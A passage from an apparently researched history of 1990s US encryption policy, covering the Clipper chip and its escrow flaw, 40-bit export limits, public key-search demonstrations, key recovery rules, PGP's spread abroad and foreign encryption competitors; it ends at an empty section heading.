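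The argument is fair, since a buyer will accept a back door if he is not worried about whoever holds the key. But it limits the market to people with nothing to fear from Washington, and Walker thought that foreign citizens would generally share Americans' concerns. He added that governments might agree to share escrowed keys with each other but had made little visible progress. The National Research Council considered purchases by foreign governments for secure communications "highly unlikely". These were all predictions, and Clipper did so badly at home that its failure is little direct evidence of how foreign customers would have treated a chip that Americans had already adopted.

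### Criminals could buy something else

Clipper also had to be useful to the police, since it was created to help them. Walker complained that the administration had never produced anything like a business plan for this, so he drew one up for the Senate.

Walker started with 500 million telephones in the United States. AT&T hoped to sell at least as many encrypting phones as there were STU-IIIs, the secure phones officials used for classified calls. There were about 250,000 of those, equal to 0.05% of all telephones. He then assumed 1,000 wiretap orders a year with five tapped phones each, or 5,000 taps. If the people under investigation bought Clipper phones at the same rate as everyone else, the police would encounter one in 0.05% of those taps, or 2.5 a year. He put the running cost of the two escrow centres at $6 million a year, so each of those 2.5 taps would cost $2.4 million in escrow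 expenses, on top of the roughly $50,000 that an ordinary wiretap cost.

| Clipper phones in use | Share of US phones | Escrowed taps a year | Escrow cost per tap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250,000 | 0.05% | 2.5 | $2.4 million |
| 2.5 million | 0.5% | 25 | $240,000 |
| 25 million | 5% | 250 | $24,000 |

Walker's assumptions favored the government. NIST itself estimated the running cost at $16 million a year, which would raise the first-row figure to $6.4 million. Actual sales were also far below his lowest case. Even if all 15,000 of AT&T's phones had contained Clipper, his method would predict about one escrowed wiretap every seven years.

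The assumption that criminals buy phones like everyone else is also too favorable to Clipper. Walker expected careless criminals to buy no encryption, so that an ordinary wiretap would catch them, and careful ones to buy a phone without escrow, which AT&T would sell them. Criminals could also encrypt a message with DES before passing it to an escrowed device. NIST confirmed to the Senate that an investigator could not detect the DES encryption until after decrypting the escrowed layer.

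Another defense of the policy was that perhaps the government never expected to catch anyone through escrow, and only wanted to offer the public strong encryption in a form that criminals would avoid. The system could then succeed even if nobody ever requested a key. But this would work only if the escrowed product were so common that criminals had trouble finding anything else, and buying 9,000 phones could not make it that common. Walker also pointed out that officials guarding keys nobody asked for would probably grow careless, leaving law-abiding customers exposed.

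This objection, unlike those about trust and cost, is about whether the chip was worthwhile for the government. Fixing the problem would have required a law against the alternatives, which the administration had promised not to seek.

### The flaw that Matt Blaze found

Blaze's experiments on the NSA's Capstone card in the spring of 1994 had shown that a 16-bit checksum was too short to guarantee that a LEAF was genuine. He concluded that someone could build a device that worked with ordinary escrowed devices and had the full protection of Skipjack, but sent a LEAF the police could not use.

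He also wrote in his draft paper that the flaw did not help anyone read another person's messages. The draft gave the time needed to defeat the check as 28 minutes, which was far too long to wait at the start of a phone call but less of an obstacle for e-mail and stored files, for which the NSA intended the card.

The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. On 2 June NIST (1994) responded that the designers had known about the weakness and accepted it. A technical fact sheet explained how they had arrived at a 16-bit checksum. Communications engineers disliked the checksum because a single transmission error in the LEAF could stop a call from connecting. Industry at first opposed having one, then agreed on condition that the whole LEAF stayed within 128 bits. The session key took 80 bits. The designers increased the chip's serial number from a planned 25 bits to 32 so that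 several manufacturers could have their own ranges of numbers, leaving 16 bits for the checksum.

The designers added those seven bits to the serial number to leave room for competing manufacturers, who never entered the market. If they had added the bits to the checksum instead, a search would have taken 128 times as long, or about two and a half days at the speed in Blaze's draft.

In CyberWire Dispatch's *Jacking in from the SNAFU Port* (1994), a news report circulated online, AT&T's spokesman went further than NIST and said the findings had nothing to do with the Clipper phone, because its users, unlike the card's, could not get at the LEAF. This was true of the phone as AT&T sold it, but the card's chip included all of Clipper's functions, and the check was meant for people who would not use the equipment as sold. An NSA source told the reporter that the paper was "a major embarrassment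 for the program", but containable. The NSA added safeguards to the production version of the card.

NIST's best argument was that hardly anyone would bother with Blaze's method, because anyone who wanted to avoid the police could use a device without escrow or add a second layer of encryption. This was a persuasive reason not to worry about the flaw, but critics had been making the same point against Clipper itself for a year.

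Blaze's paper, which Kehl and colleagues call the "final death blow", came too late to explain the poor sales, since the comments, the poll and Walker's testimony all predate the publicity. It is also not obvious why the flaw should have put off customers. Their calls were as secure as before, and customers who disliked escrow had, if anything, reason to be encouraged, because the flaw gave them a way around it. The paper certainly damaged the government's reputation for competence, which buyers had to take on faith.

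In 2011, Blaze thought his paper might have hastened Clipper's end, but that escrow would probably have failed even with a sounder mechanism. His reasons were the cost of hardware and the difficulty of protecting a growing database of keys that would attract every serious eavesdropper. The first reason has held up well, but nobody ever tested the second, because the database never grew large enough to be worth much to a thief.

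### The end of Clipper

The administration began to retreat within weeks. On 20 July 1994 Vice President Al Gore wrote to Maria Cantwell, a congresswoman who wanted looser export rules, that the escrow standard would apply only to voice calls, not to computer data. By January 1995 an analyst quoted in the Wall Street Journal was calling the chip "dead".

AT&T kept selling the phones for a while. It planned to release a Clipper-compatible attachment for Motorola mobile phones in the spring of 1996, but Crypto Museum describes the chip as defunct by that year. AT&T later sold the division that made the phones. The federal standard remained in effect after the market for it had disappeared. NIST had told the Senate in 1994 that it should, however few private customers adopted it.

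Officials still wanted escrow, and from 1995 they proposed a version for software. It addressed several of the complaints about Clipper, since the cipher would be unclassified and private companies could hold the keys. Software companies that adopted it would be able to export products with 64-bit keys instead of 40-bit keys.

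## Weakened encryption for foreign buyers, 1992 to 1998

### The 40-bit deal

The 40-bit limit that software companies wanted to escape in 1995 had begun as a concession to them. Mel Levine, a California congressman, had introduced a bill to allow the export of any commercially available encryption program. The NSA then agreed to a compromise, according to Reason's *Code Words* (1992). On 17 July 1992 the Bush administration and the Software Publishers Association, a trade group, agreed on two ciphers, RC2 and RC4, owned by RSA Data Security. The State Department would readily approve exports of mass-market programs that used either cipher with a key of up to 40 bits. Industry officials could also meet the NSA twice a year to ask for further concessions.

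Companies still needed the NSA's permission to export any other cipher. Garfinkel reported that September, in *NSA allows encryption*, that mass-market software using DES still could not be exported. The computer maker NeXT had written its own, stronger encryption and had little hope of exporting it. Most sales of anything stronger than 40 bits still required an individual license.

The detailed terms appear in the Federal Register (1996), which printed the Commerce Department's version when that department took over the controls:

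- The program had to use RC2 or RC4 with a key of at most 40 bits, and could not encrypt the same data twice.
- If it used public-key cryptography to deliver the key, the numbers involved could be no longer than 512 bits.
- Neither the user nor another program could be able to change the cipher or lengthen the key.
- The company had to telephone the department for a test message and encrypt it, so that officials could check that the program worked as described.

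Officials then had seven working days to decide. Because RC2 and RC4 were trade secrets, the rule referred companies to RSA for licensing and listed its phone number.

Estimates of how long it took to break 40-bit encryption in 1992 differ. Garfinkel reported that a computer executing 100 million instructions a second would need a year to break an RC4 message, while Diffie and Landau say that a personal computer could do it in about a month. Garfinkel's estimate is more plausible. To try 2^40 keys in a year, a computer must try about 35,000 a second, which leaves roughly 2,900 instructions for each key, and RC4 has to shuffle a table of 256 numbers before each test. But a company with a few hundred workstations idle at night could finish much sooner.

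### Netscape's two browsers

The web browser made the 40-bit rule matter to the general public. Netscape, founded in 1994, sold the leading browser and designed the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL), which encrypts traffic between a browser and a website. SSL's main commercial purpose was to let shoppers send credit card numbers safely. The US edition of Netscape's browser used RC4 with a 128-bit key, while the international edition had an effective key length of 40 bits.

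The two editions had to work with the same websites, so each connection began with a negotiation:

1. The browser contacts the website's server and lists the ciphers it supports.
2. The server compares this list with its own, and the two settle on a cipher they share, normally the strongest.
3. The browser makes up a random 128-bit key. For a full-strength session it encrypts the whole key with the server's public key and sends it. For an export-grade session it encrypts only 40 of the bits and sends the other 88 openly.
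4. Both sides use the key to encrypt the rest of the session.

An eavesdropper on an export-grade session could therefore read 88 bits of the key off the line and had to search only for the remaining 40. Because the 88 exposed bits changed each time, an attacker had to repeat the search for every session. With a plain 40-bit key, he could have encrypted a standard opening message once under each of the 1.1 trillion possible keys, stored the results in a table, and used it to look up the key to every later session.

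A 128-bit session required full strength at both ends:

| Browser | Server software | Secret bits in the key |
|---|---|---|
| US edition | US edition | 128 |
| US edition | International edition | 40 |
| International edition | US edition | 40 |
| International edition | International edition | 40 |

A small picture of a key in the corner of the window had two teeth for a 128-bit session and one for a 40-bit session, but probably few users knew what the teeth meant.

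### The weak version at home

Americans could legally use the stronger browser, but it was harder to get. Under the 1996 rule, a company could offer strong encryption for download only if its system checked that the requesting computer was in the United States, warned the user about the export law, and required the user to acknowledge the warning. The international edition required none of this, and most users ended up with it, even in the United States.

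According to Kehl and colleagues, some companies left encryption out of their foreign products, and many avoided the cost of a second version by selling the export-grade one to everybody. Diffie and Landau say a second version was costly partly because security has to fit the features it protects, so engineers cannot easily add it at the end, and because the domestic and foreign versions usually had to work together. Selling the export-grade version to everybody gave Americans weaker encryption too, which the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* says the Clinton administration wanted.

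The export rule was only partly responsible. Diffie and Landau concede that companies would have paid for a separate domestic version if American customers had cared enough about security, which so far they had not. Without the rule, though, companies would not have needed a separate version to offer Americans strong encryption, because using a 128-bit key took hardly any more computation than using a 40-bit one.

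Lotus, whose Notes program handled e-mail and documents for large companies, adopted a compromise in 1996. Its international edition used 64-bit keys, but attached 24 bits of each key to the message, encrypted so that only the NSA could read them. The NSA then had to search for only the remaining 40 bits, while anyone else had to search for all 64, about 17 million times as much work. This protected Lotus's foreign customers better against thieves and competitors, but no better against the US government.

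### Two public key searches

In July 1995 Hal Finney, an American programmer, recorded an export-grade session between his Netscape browser and one of Netscape's servers. He posted the encrypted data, which contained a made-up order form, on the internet as a challenge. RC4's code had been secret until someone published it anonymously the year before, so outsiders could now write programs to search for the key.

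Damien Doligez, a French computer scientist, announced in August that he had found the key. He had used spare time on about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers, which together tried about 850,000 keys a second. The search took eight days and covered slightly more than half of the possible keys. Netscape replied that he had used roughly $10,000 worth of computing to read one message and would have to repeat the work for the next. That cost protected a shopper's credit card number reasonably well, but it gave much less protection to a company's bid for a large contract.

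The time needed to find a 40-bit key soon fell. In January 1997 Ian Goldberg, a graduate student at Berkeley, found one in three and a half hours with about 250 workstations. That June, volunteers using thousands of computers linked over the internet found a 56-bit DES key after months of searching.

EFF then paid for a machine that only searched for DES keys. It cost less than $250,000 and contained about 1,800 custom chips, each with 24 search units. Each unit tried one key after another on a piece of the encrypted message and reported any result that looked like ordinary text. In July 1998 the machine found a DES key in 56 hours, after trying about a quarter of the possible keys.

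| | August 1995 | July 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Cipher and key length | RC4, 40 bits | DES, 56 bits |
| Equipment | About 120 workstations and a few parallel computers | One machine with about 1,800 custom chips |
| Keys tried per second | 850,000 | 90 billion |
| Time to find the key | 8 days | 56 hours |
| Time to try every key | 15 days | 9 days |

The last row follows from the others. Doligez's computers would have needed 15 days to try every 40-bit key and 65,536 times as long to try every 56-bit DES key. EFF's machine was about 106,000 times as fast, so it would have needed a little over nine days to try every DES key. In three years, the speed of the best public search had grown by more than enough to offset the move from 40-bit to 56-bit keys. At 90 billion keys a second, EFF's machine could have tried every 40-bit key in 12 seconds.

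This increase in speed came more from using chips designed for a single task than from general improvements in computers, which would account for a factor of four over three years if speeds doubled every 18 months. A government could have used such chips earlier. In 1993 the Canadian cryptographer Michael Wiener had published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a DES key in an average of three and a half hours. Specialists had assumed for years that the NSA could break DES, and the EFF machine gave the public proof that it was feasible.

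A 128-bit key is 72 bits longer than a DES key, so a machine as fast as EFF's would need about 120 billion billion years to try every possible key.

### Escrow through the export rules

According to Kehl and colleagues, critics called the 1995 software escrow proposal "Clipper II" and a revised 1996 version "Clipper III". Officials increasingly used the term "key recovery" because key escrow had acquired a bad reputation.

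On 1 October 1996 Vice President Gore announced that companies could instead export 56-bit encryption, including DES, with no government access to the keys, if they promised to develop key recovery products within two years. President Clinton provided the legal basis on 15 November with Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (White House, 1996). The order moved control of encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department, except for items designed for military use. The transfer and the new export terms took effect on 30 December.

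The transfer changed less than it seemed to. The Commerce Department normally had to take foreign availability into account, but the executive order exempted encryption from that requirement. Clinton determined that exports could do harm "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" elsewhere, and that the government could not argue the question in public or in court without revealing secrets. Companies therefore still faced the main disadvantage of the old munitions label, which was that regulators did not have to consider whether foreign buyers could get similar products elsewhere. The Justice Department also gained a role in reviewing licences, and the State Department's staff moved to Commerce along with the work. Diffie and Landau report that many people therefore expected little to change.

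Under the new rules, a company had four ways to export encryption:

- For mass-market software with 40-bit RC2 or RC4, the seven-day review continued.
- For a cipher of up to 56 bits without key recovery, the company had to file a plan for developing or marketing key recovery products. The permission ran for six months at a time and ended on 31 December 1998.
- For a key recovery product, there was no limit on key length after a single review.
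- For anything else, the company needed a licence, which officials considered case by case.

A plan was a letter from senior management that set milestones, and the company had to show progress towards them to renew its permission to export. The government estimated that a plan would take 40 hours to prepare and each progress report eight. A company could therefore export DES for two years if it promised to meet the milestones, did a few weeks of paperwork, and spent enough on key recovery to satisfy the officials who read its reports.

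The Federal Register set out stricter conditions for the key recovery products themselves. A product could not encrypt anything until officials with legal authority could recover the key without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A key recovery agent had to hold the key, or other information that would unlock the message, and hand it over within two hours of a lawful request. The agent's staff needed either a Secret clearance or a clean criminal record and a good credit check. A customer could act as its own agent if it kept the people who handled government requests independent of the rest of the organisation. But Washington still had to approve whoever held a foreign customer's keys, and the agent would not tell the customer when it released one.

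### What the companies delivered

By the autumn of 1997, forty companies had filed plans, including some of the largest American hardware and software makers. The government had approved 32 of the plans and rejected none, according to the Commerce Department's report on its 1997 export controls. Only eight companies had submitted a key recovery product, and four of those products had been approved. *BXA, UK Ban, McCain-Kerrey* (Young, 1998), a mailing list post, relays a February 1998 speech in which William Reinsch, who ran the department's export bureau, counted 47 approved plans and five pending. By December, more than 60 companies had accepted the offer, and the government had approved more than 20 key recovery products.

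Officials cited these numbers as evidence that the policy was working. The numbers do show that companies would cooperate with a government scheme in return for access to foreign markets, which the Clipper programme had never really shown. However, clearance to export a product does not mean that anyone bought it. According to the same report, industry had told the department in early 1997 that there was no market for key recovery. The number of plans is therefore better evidence of how much companies wanted to sell DES abroad than of demand for key recovery.

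Few companies received an outright refusal. In 1997 the department received 2,076 applications for encryption licences and approved 1,801, worth $4.7 billion, though some licences covered up to ten years of sales. In the first nine months of the new system it rejected 20. The number of rejections understates the effect of the controls, much of which took place when companies designed their products. Companies had little reason to apply for a licence they did not expect to get, and a company that had already weakened its product to 40 bits needed no licence.

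### The cryptographers' report

In May 1997 eleven cryptographers and security specialists, including Blaze, Diffie and Ronald Rivest, a co-inventor of the RSA cipher, published *The Risks of Key Recovery, Key Escrow, and Trusted Third-Party Encryption*. They examined what it would take to give the government the access it wanted, which was secret, within hours, and to nearly all encrypted data. They did not address whether the government should have access to encrypted messages.

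Their first objection was that key recovery creates a second way to read a message, which attackers and corrupt employees can use, not just the police. Normally, only the sender and recipient have to protect the key. With key recovery, an agent must also protect the keys of thousands of customers, and a thief who breaks in once can get all of them.

Recovery also conflicts with forward secrecy, an important feature of modern encryption. Two devices can agree on a fresh key for each conversation, as AT&T's phones did, and destroy it afterwards. Nobody can then decrypt a recording of the conversation, even by stealing the devices. A recovery system has to preserve some means of decrypting the recording, so users lose this protection even if the police never investigate them.

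The specialists considered scale the hardest problem. A worldwide system would have to connect thousands of products and recovery agents with millions of users and tens of thousands of police agencies. At any hour, agents would have to verify and respond to a request within two hours, even if it came from a foreign police force they had never dealt with. The specialists judged that building such a system securely was "far beyond the experience and current competency of the field" (quoted in Kehl et al.). Even in Clipper, a far simpler system, the NSA's own designers had produced a LEAF that users could defeat.

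The report acknowledged that businesses sometimes want to recover keys. A company may lose important files if an employee forgets a password or dies. But it can keep its own spare key for stored files, and it has little reason to keep one for phone calls, because the parties can call again if a call fails. The police mainly wanted access to communications, where there was almost no commercial demand for key recovery.

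The government replied that it had no particular design in mind. In his February 1998 speech, Reinsch said that officials did not "focus narrowly on a single technology" and expected the market to choose. Officials supported ten pilot projects to show that key recovery could work, and argued that businesses would come to want it for their own purposes. They also pointed out that criminals kept using telephones despite knowing that the police could tap them. But criminals had few alternatives to the telephone, whereas they could avoid key recovery as easily as they could have avoided Clipper.

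Leaving the design to the market was a fair reply to the complaint that the government was imposing a bad design. It did not address the report's central argument. That argument was about the requirements for secrecy, speed and near-universal coverage, so it applied to any design that met them.

The plan also needed the cooperation of other governments, because a worldwide system required recovery agents that each country's police could use. In early 1997 the United States asked the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, to recommend key recovery. Kehl and colleagues say that the organisation's final guidelines amounted to a statement against the idea. The Commerce Department said only that the guidelines "allow for" a global system, not that they recommended one. The European Commission rejected the American proposals later that year, partly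 because it expected them to be ineffective.

During 1998 officials began to relax their demands and gave favourable treatment to "recoverable" products, such as a router that encrypts a company's traffic as it leaves the building. The network's administrator can read the traffic before the router encrypts it and give it to the police, so no outside firm needs to hold a key. This avoided the dangers of a large store of keys, but it did not let the police read messages that users had already encrypted on their own computers.

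On 16 September 1998 Gore announced that companies could export 56-bit products without promising key recovery, more than three months before the two-year offer was due to expire, according to the Commerce Department's report on 1998. EFF had publicly broken DES two months earlier. By then, Diffie and Landau recall, users around the world had come to expect 128-bit keys.

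## Foreign suppliers and free software, 1991 to 1999

American companies usually needed an individual licence to sell 128-bit encryption abroad, but foreign customers could get it from other sources. Some downloaded it free, and others bought it from companies in countries such as Germany and Ireland. There is very good evidence that strong encryption was available outside the United States, but the evidence that American companies lost much business as a result is a lot weaker, and much of it comes from people who wanted looser rules.

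### How PGP left the country

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting e-mail. A Senate bill that year included a non-binding resolution that, if binding, would have forced makers of secure communications equipment to build in trap doors for the government. In a 1996 court statement, *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, he explains that he wanted Americans to have good encryption before it became illegal. He gave the program away so it would spread widely.

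PGP generates a random key for each message, encrypts the message with it, and then encrypts the key with the recipient's public key. Zimmermann soon replaced his own message cipher with IDEA, a Swiss design with a 128-bit key, so the US government was trying to prevent the export of a program whose main cipher had come from abroad.

Zimmermann sent PGP to friends, and one of them posted it to Usenet, a worldwide network of discussion groups. The friend marked the posting "US only" at Zimmermann's request. Zimmermann later admitted he had thought the label controlled where the posting went, but it did not, and PGP soon spread abroad.

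The US Customs Service investigated Zimmermann for three years on suspicion of illegally exporting PGP. In November 1994 its officers questioned him at an airport near Washington on his return from a speaking tour. He faced up to 51 months in prison, according to Charles Arthur in The Independent. IEEE's *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation* (1996) reported that prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996. Zimmermann maintained throughout that he had not put the program on the internet himself. By the time the case ended, he was describing PGP as the worldwide standard for encrypting e-mail. The investigation had failed to contain the program, though it may have discouraged other American programmers from trying the same thing.

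### Exporting a program as a book

Programmers write source code, which people can read, and a compiler turns it into a form that a computer can run. Zimmermann published PGP's source code so that others could check it for weaknesses. In March 1995 MIT Press published it as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read.

In January the publisher had asked the State Department to confirm that the export controls did not cover the book. When it got no answer, it wrote again, and then published anyway. Zimmermann heard informally that the State Department, the Commerce Department and the NSA could not agree on a reply. Officials had accepted that the ciphers printed in another book were in the public domain, but had ruled that a floppy disk with essentially the same code was a defence article. Lawsuits over this distinction were already under way.

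Michael Hortmann, a mathematician at the University of Bremen, bought the PGP book and rebuilt the program by scanning the pages. The foreword warned that the book might not be exportable, but Hortmann (1995) observed in *new source of PGP sourcecode* that international booksellers seemed to ignore this.

The Commerce Department's later rules exempted printed source code, and Zimmermann's company, Pretty Good Privacy, Inc., cited the exemption in its licence for PGP 5.0. The company published that version in June 1997 as 12 volumes containing 6,000 pages of code. Activists took the books to Norway for scanning, according to The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned*. Scanners misread characters, and a single wrong character can stop a program from compiling. According to *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, about 80 volunteers proofread the result, and some of them finished the job at a computer-security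 gathering that summer.

A copy of the same version had already appeared on a Dutch server, presumably in breach of American law, so private users in Europe did not have to wait for the scanned copy. The scanned copy was mainly useful to people who wanted a legal one, such as companies that did business in the United States.

### Why one copy was enough

To keep a program inside the country, the government had to stop every copy from leaving. Copying software costs almost nothing, the copy works as well as the original, and anyone who has one can supply others. If every holder gave PGP to one new person each week, a single copy would become a million in 20 weeks. After the first export, all further copying could take place abroad, where American officials had little practical power to stop it. Smuggling an encrypting phone abroad, by contrast, supplies only one customer, because each additional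 customer needs another manufactured phone.

Although PGP was free, most people who sent e-mail in the 1990s never used it, because they had to install it, create their own keys and persuade their correspondents to do the same. PGP gave strong encryption to those who looked for it, including the human rights groups that Zimmermann describes and no doubt some criminals. It hindered the NSA's bulk interception much less, because most messages stayed unencrypted.

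### An Australian library for web encryption

SSLeay was a more serious problem for the policy because people could use it without knowing it existed. It was a library, a collection of code that programmers build into their own products. Eric Young, a programmer in Brisbane, wrote it with Tim Hudson to implement Netscape's SSL encryption.

Netscape had to weaken the browsers and server programs it exported, but Young did not face that restriction. RSA's patent on its public-key method applied only in the United States, so foreign programmers did not have to pay to use the method. Young and Hudson gave the library away under a licence that let companies put it in commercial products. John Davidson, an Australian journalist, reported that people considered it the most popular free security system in the world. The Mozilla browser and Stronghold, a web server from the Californian company C2Net,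 both included the code, according to a Wired story that Linux Today carried in January 1999.

One programmer could give all of a product's users strong encryption by choosing to include a library. RSA's parent company bought SSLeay and hired its developers, but the licence let others keep working on the existing code. Other programmers continued it as OpenSSL, which later secured a large share of the world's web servers.

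Diffie and Landau list the rise of open-source software, whose code anyone may read and reuse, among the forces that made the government relax its export rules in 2000. Both worked for the computer maker Sun Microsystems and campaigned for looser rules.

### Brokat and the German banks

Brokat, a company founded near Stuttgart in 1994, is the best-documented case of a foreign company that profited from the export rules. German banks wanted to offer accounts over the internet, but most of their customers had the international edition of an American browser, which used 40-bit encryption. A director of Bank 24, a Deutsche Bank subsidiary, worried that someone could break into a session encrypted this way.

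Brokat sold the banks a program for their servers. When a customer connected, the browser downloaded a small program, or applet, which set up its own encrypted link with the bank using a 128-bit key. The customer kept the same browser and did not have to install anything.

By April 1997 Brokat had annual revenue of about $6 million and more than 30 banks and financial institutions as customers. Its staff had grown from 30 to 110 in a year, according to *U.S. Restrictions on Exports Aid German Software Maker* (Andrews, 1997). Netscape's head of public policy complained to Andrews that Netscape could sell its product to Citibank but not to Deutsche Bank.

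Brokat could also sell to American banks, since the United States did not restrict imports of encryption. But an American bank that sent the applet to a customer overseas would be exporting encryption. Brokat had to ask the NSA to let American companies send its German software back out of the country, and it announced in October 1997 that the government had agreed.

The most quoted figure about Brokat comes from a report that the President's Export Council Subcommittee on Encryption adopted in September 1998. The subcommittee's members were outsiders, many from industry, who advised the Commerce Department on export policy. They credited Brokat with half of the European internet banking market and said it had 250 employees, 20 of them in the United States. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) reprints the report in full.

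The panel gave no source for the 50% figure, and the market was young. Andrews wrote that Bank 24 had about 110,000 customers who used it over the internet. Six months later, Brokat said that just over 15,000 were using the new banking application. Half of such a market was worth having, but it was very small compared with the sales of Microsoft or Netscape.

The panel was more concerned that Brokat had then used encryption to win customers for its other banking software. As a result, encryption now brought in 10% or less of its revenue. American Banker's *Electronic Commerce Software Firm Takes Wholesale Path into U.S* later reported that the company had 420 employees and 1,600 customers, and that security had been a main selling point in its early years. An American company that could not offer strong encryption might therefore lose a contract worth ten times as much as the encryption.

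The banks' customers, however, kept using American browsers. Netscape and Microsoft teamed up with Brokat to sell their own internet software to Germany's biggest banks, so they lost only part of each sale.

### American companies that went abroad

The advisory panel reported that many American companies were encouraging foreign partners to add their own encryption to the companies' software. This was legal but risky, because an American who gave the partner technical help could break the export rules. C2Net, for example, worked with a London company, UK Web, and the two advertised encryption developed entirely outside the United States.

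Sun tried this on a larger scale. In May 1997 it announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a company formed by scientists from the former Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10% of Elvis+ and planned to ship the software from distributors in third countries (Bank, 1997, *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy*). Jim Bidzos, the president of RSA Data Security, called the move "blatant and in-your-face" and meant it as praise. He said that unless the government stopped Sun, Sun's competitors would have to do the same.

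The government delayed Sun without ever refusing permission. The Commerce Department began examining whether Sun had given the Russians technical assistance. *NSA Requests Source Code From Elvis+* (Gage, 1997) reports that the NSA asked for the product's source code and that the head of Elvis+ refused to hand over all of it. By March 1998 the review had lasted nine months, and Sun had still not released software that customers had expected in August 1997. Sun's lawyers had advised that it needed no permission, but the US government was a major customer, and a Sun vice president said the company felt it should be a "good citizen".

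The delay had kept Sun out of the market. Meanwhile, the Sun executive behind the plan had resigned to start a security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+. *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System* (Clark, 1998) reported that they intended to employ much of the Russian team that had written the software.

In January 1999, after months of negotiation with the Commerce Department, RSA opened a subsidiary in Brisbane, hired Young and Hudson, and began selling a commercial product based on SSLeay. The company could sell the product without special licences and with keys of any length, provided it contained no American technology and no American employee worked on it, according to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999). Bidzos said RSA had no other way to compete abroad with rivals such as Baltimore Technologies of Ireland, Tech Monitor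 reported.

RSA kept the revenue under this arrangement, but the government's conditions ensured that the engineering jobs and expertise would be in Australia. The advisory panel had complained of the same effect four months earlier, naming German, Swiss, Canadian, Russian and Israeli companies as beneficiaries of American policy.

### Counting foreign products

Surveys give a better idea of how common the alternatives were than a few companies can. Stephen Walker's company, Trusted Information Systems, started counting foreign encryption products in April 1993, and Walker presented the results to Congress. By December 1997 its researchers had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries. Hoffman and his colleagues at George Washington University updated the count in the spring of 1999. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and checked trade magazines and buyers'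 guides, but found most of the new products by searching the web.

After three weeks they had 805 products from 35 countries. Britain had the most, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. At least 167 used one of five ciphers that the researchers classed as strong, usually Triple DES, which applies DES three times with two or three keys.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry lobby group that wanted looser export rules, helped pay for the survey. Two of the five authors worked for Network Associates, which had bought Walker's research division and also owned PGP. The lobby group and these two authors had an interest in a high total. However, the survey named the products and their makers, so officials could check whether they existed, and if the total is wrong, it is probably too low. The bigger problem is that people read too much into the total.

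The rise from 656 to 805 foreign products in 17 months reflects the researchers' searching as well as the market's growth, so foreign companies did not necessarily release 149 new products in that time. Mexico's count, for example, went from one to six because the researchers discovered a company founded in 1996, and some of its products may have been on sale before the earlier count.

Only about a fifth of the products were on the strong list. Many of the rest used DES, which EFF had broken the year before. The list is conservative because it leaves out products whose only strong cipher was 128-bit RC4, which Netscape used in the American version of its browser.

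A count of foreign products also gives a hobbyist's free program the same weight as the products of Check Point, an Israeli company that led the world market for firewalls and had revenue of $43.8 million in the first quarter of 1999. John Markoff pointed out in a New York Times article that the survey offered no evidence of how much anyone abroad used encryption. The article is included in the record of a June 1999 Senate hearing, the Senate Commerce Committee's *S. 798, The Promote Reliable On-Line Transactions to Encourage Commerce and Trade* (2002). Even the advisory panel, which thought the export rules were hurting American companies, said that counting foreign products was not an accurate way to measure the harm.

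The survey is also a poor guide to quality. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be about equally good on average and equally variable. They based this on products that the Network Associates laboratory had bought or downloaded over the years, but reported no test results. The NSA had evaluated 28 foreign programs for a 1996 government study and found some of them less secure than advertised. The Commerce Department's press release, which the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) has posted in *PRD/NSC 48*, does not give the number that fell short. According to the release, customers could not tell how strong a product was and sometimes chose a foreign one because of its label.

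In *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) tried to repeat the count, partly by asking readers of Schneier's blog for suggestions.

| Count | Foreign products | American products |
|---|---|---|
| December 1997 | 656 | 963 |
| June 1999 | 805 | Not recounted |
| February 2016 | 546 | 304 |

Neither the 1999 nor the 2016 researchers claimed to have found every product, so the lower total in 2016 is weak evidence of a real decline. Very few of the 1999 products were still on the 2016 list. Many of the foreign alternatives that Congress heard about had disappeared or changed their names by then. But customers did not need any particular product to survive, because others replaced it. Of the foreign products on the 2016 list, 44% were free.

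The 2016 list also shows how hard it is to assign free software to a country. Schneier and colleagues listed OpenSSL under Australia. After the anonymous developers of TrueCrypt, a disk encryption program, abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania each continued a version of it.

### What foreign customers heard about American encryption

Some foreign companies used the export rules in their advertising, and Hoffman and colleagues quote eight of them. JCP, a British company, told customers that exported American tools were "crippled" and that an amateur attack had broken one in 56 hours, a reference to EFF's custom-built machine. Data Fellows of Finland promised "much more security" than export-controlled American products.

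Most of these companies advertised longer keys or freedom from American paperwork. Only two of the eight mentioned government access to keys. Cybernetica, in Estonia, promised "no backdoors", and Utimaco, in Germany, guaranteed that no national escrow requirement could endanger its product.

The advisory panel thought suspicion of back doors was more widespread than that. It reported that foreign governments and local security companies often told customers that all American encryption products contained a back door for the US government. The claim was false, and most exported products just had short keys. But it was easy to believe because Washington had spent two years promoting key recovery, and Lotus had given the NSA part of every key in its international edition.

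The panel blamed American policy for only part of the damage. Some governments disliked key recovery, and others would never have trusted a foreign security product. For them, the panel wrote, the rumour might be just "a handy stick to beat U.S. products with". In January 1999 India's defence research organisation warned the country's Central Vigilance Commission, an anti-corruption body, that exported American encryption was too weak to rely on. The commission responded that it might require Indian banks to buy Indian security software. The complaint was about weak encryption rather than back doors, and it also suited Indian suppliers.

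The panel did not estimate how many sales the back-door rumour prevented, and its members heard about foreign customers largely through companies that wanted the policy changed. Its report is good evidence that salesmen and officials abroad used the rumour, but weaker evidence that customers acted on it. By 2016 the rumour seems to have had little commercial use. Three years after Edward Snowden's disclosures about NSA surveillance, Schneier and colleagues found that makers of foreign encryption rarely mentioned possible NSA back doors in their marketing.

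### Whether American companies lost the market

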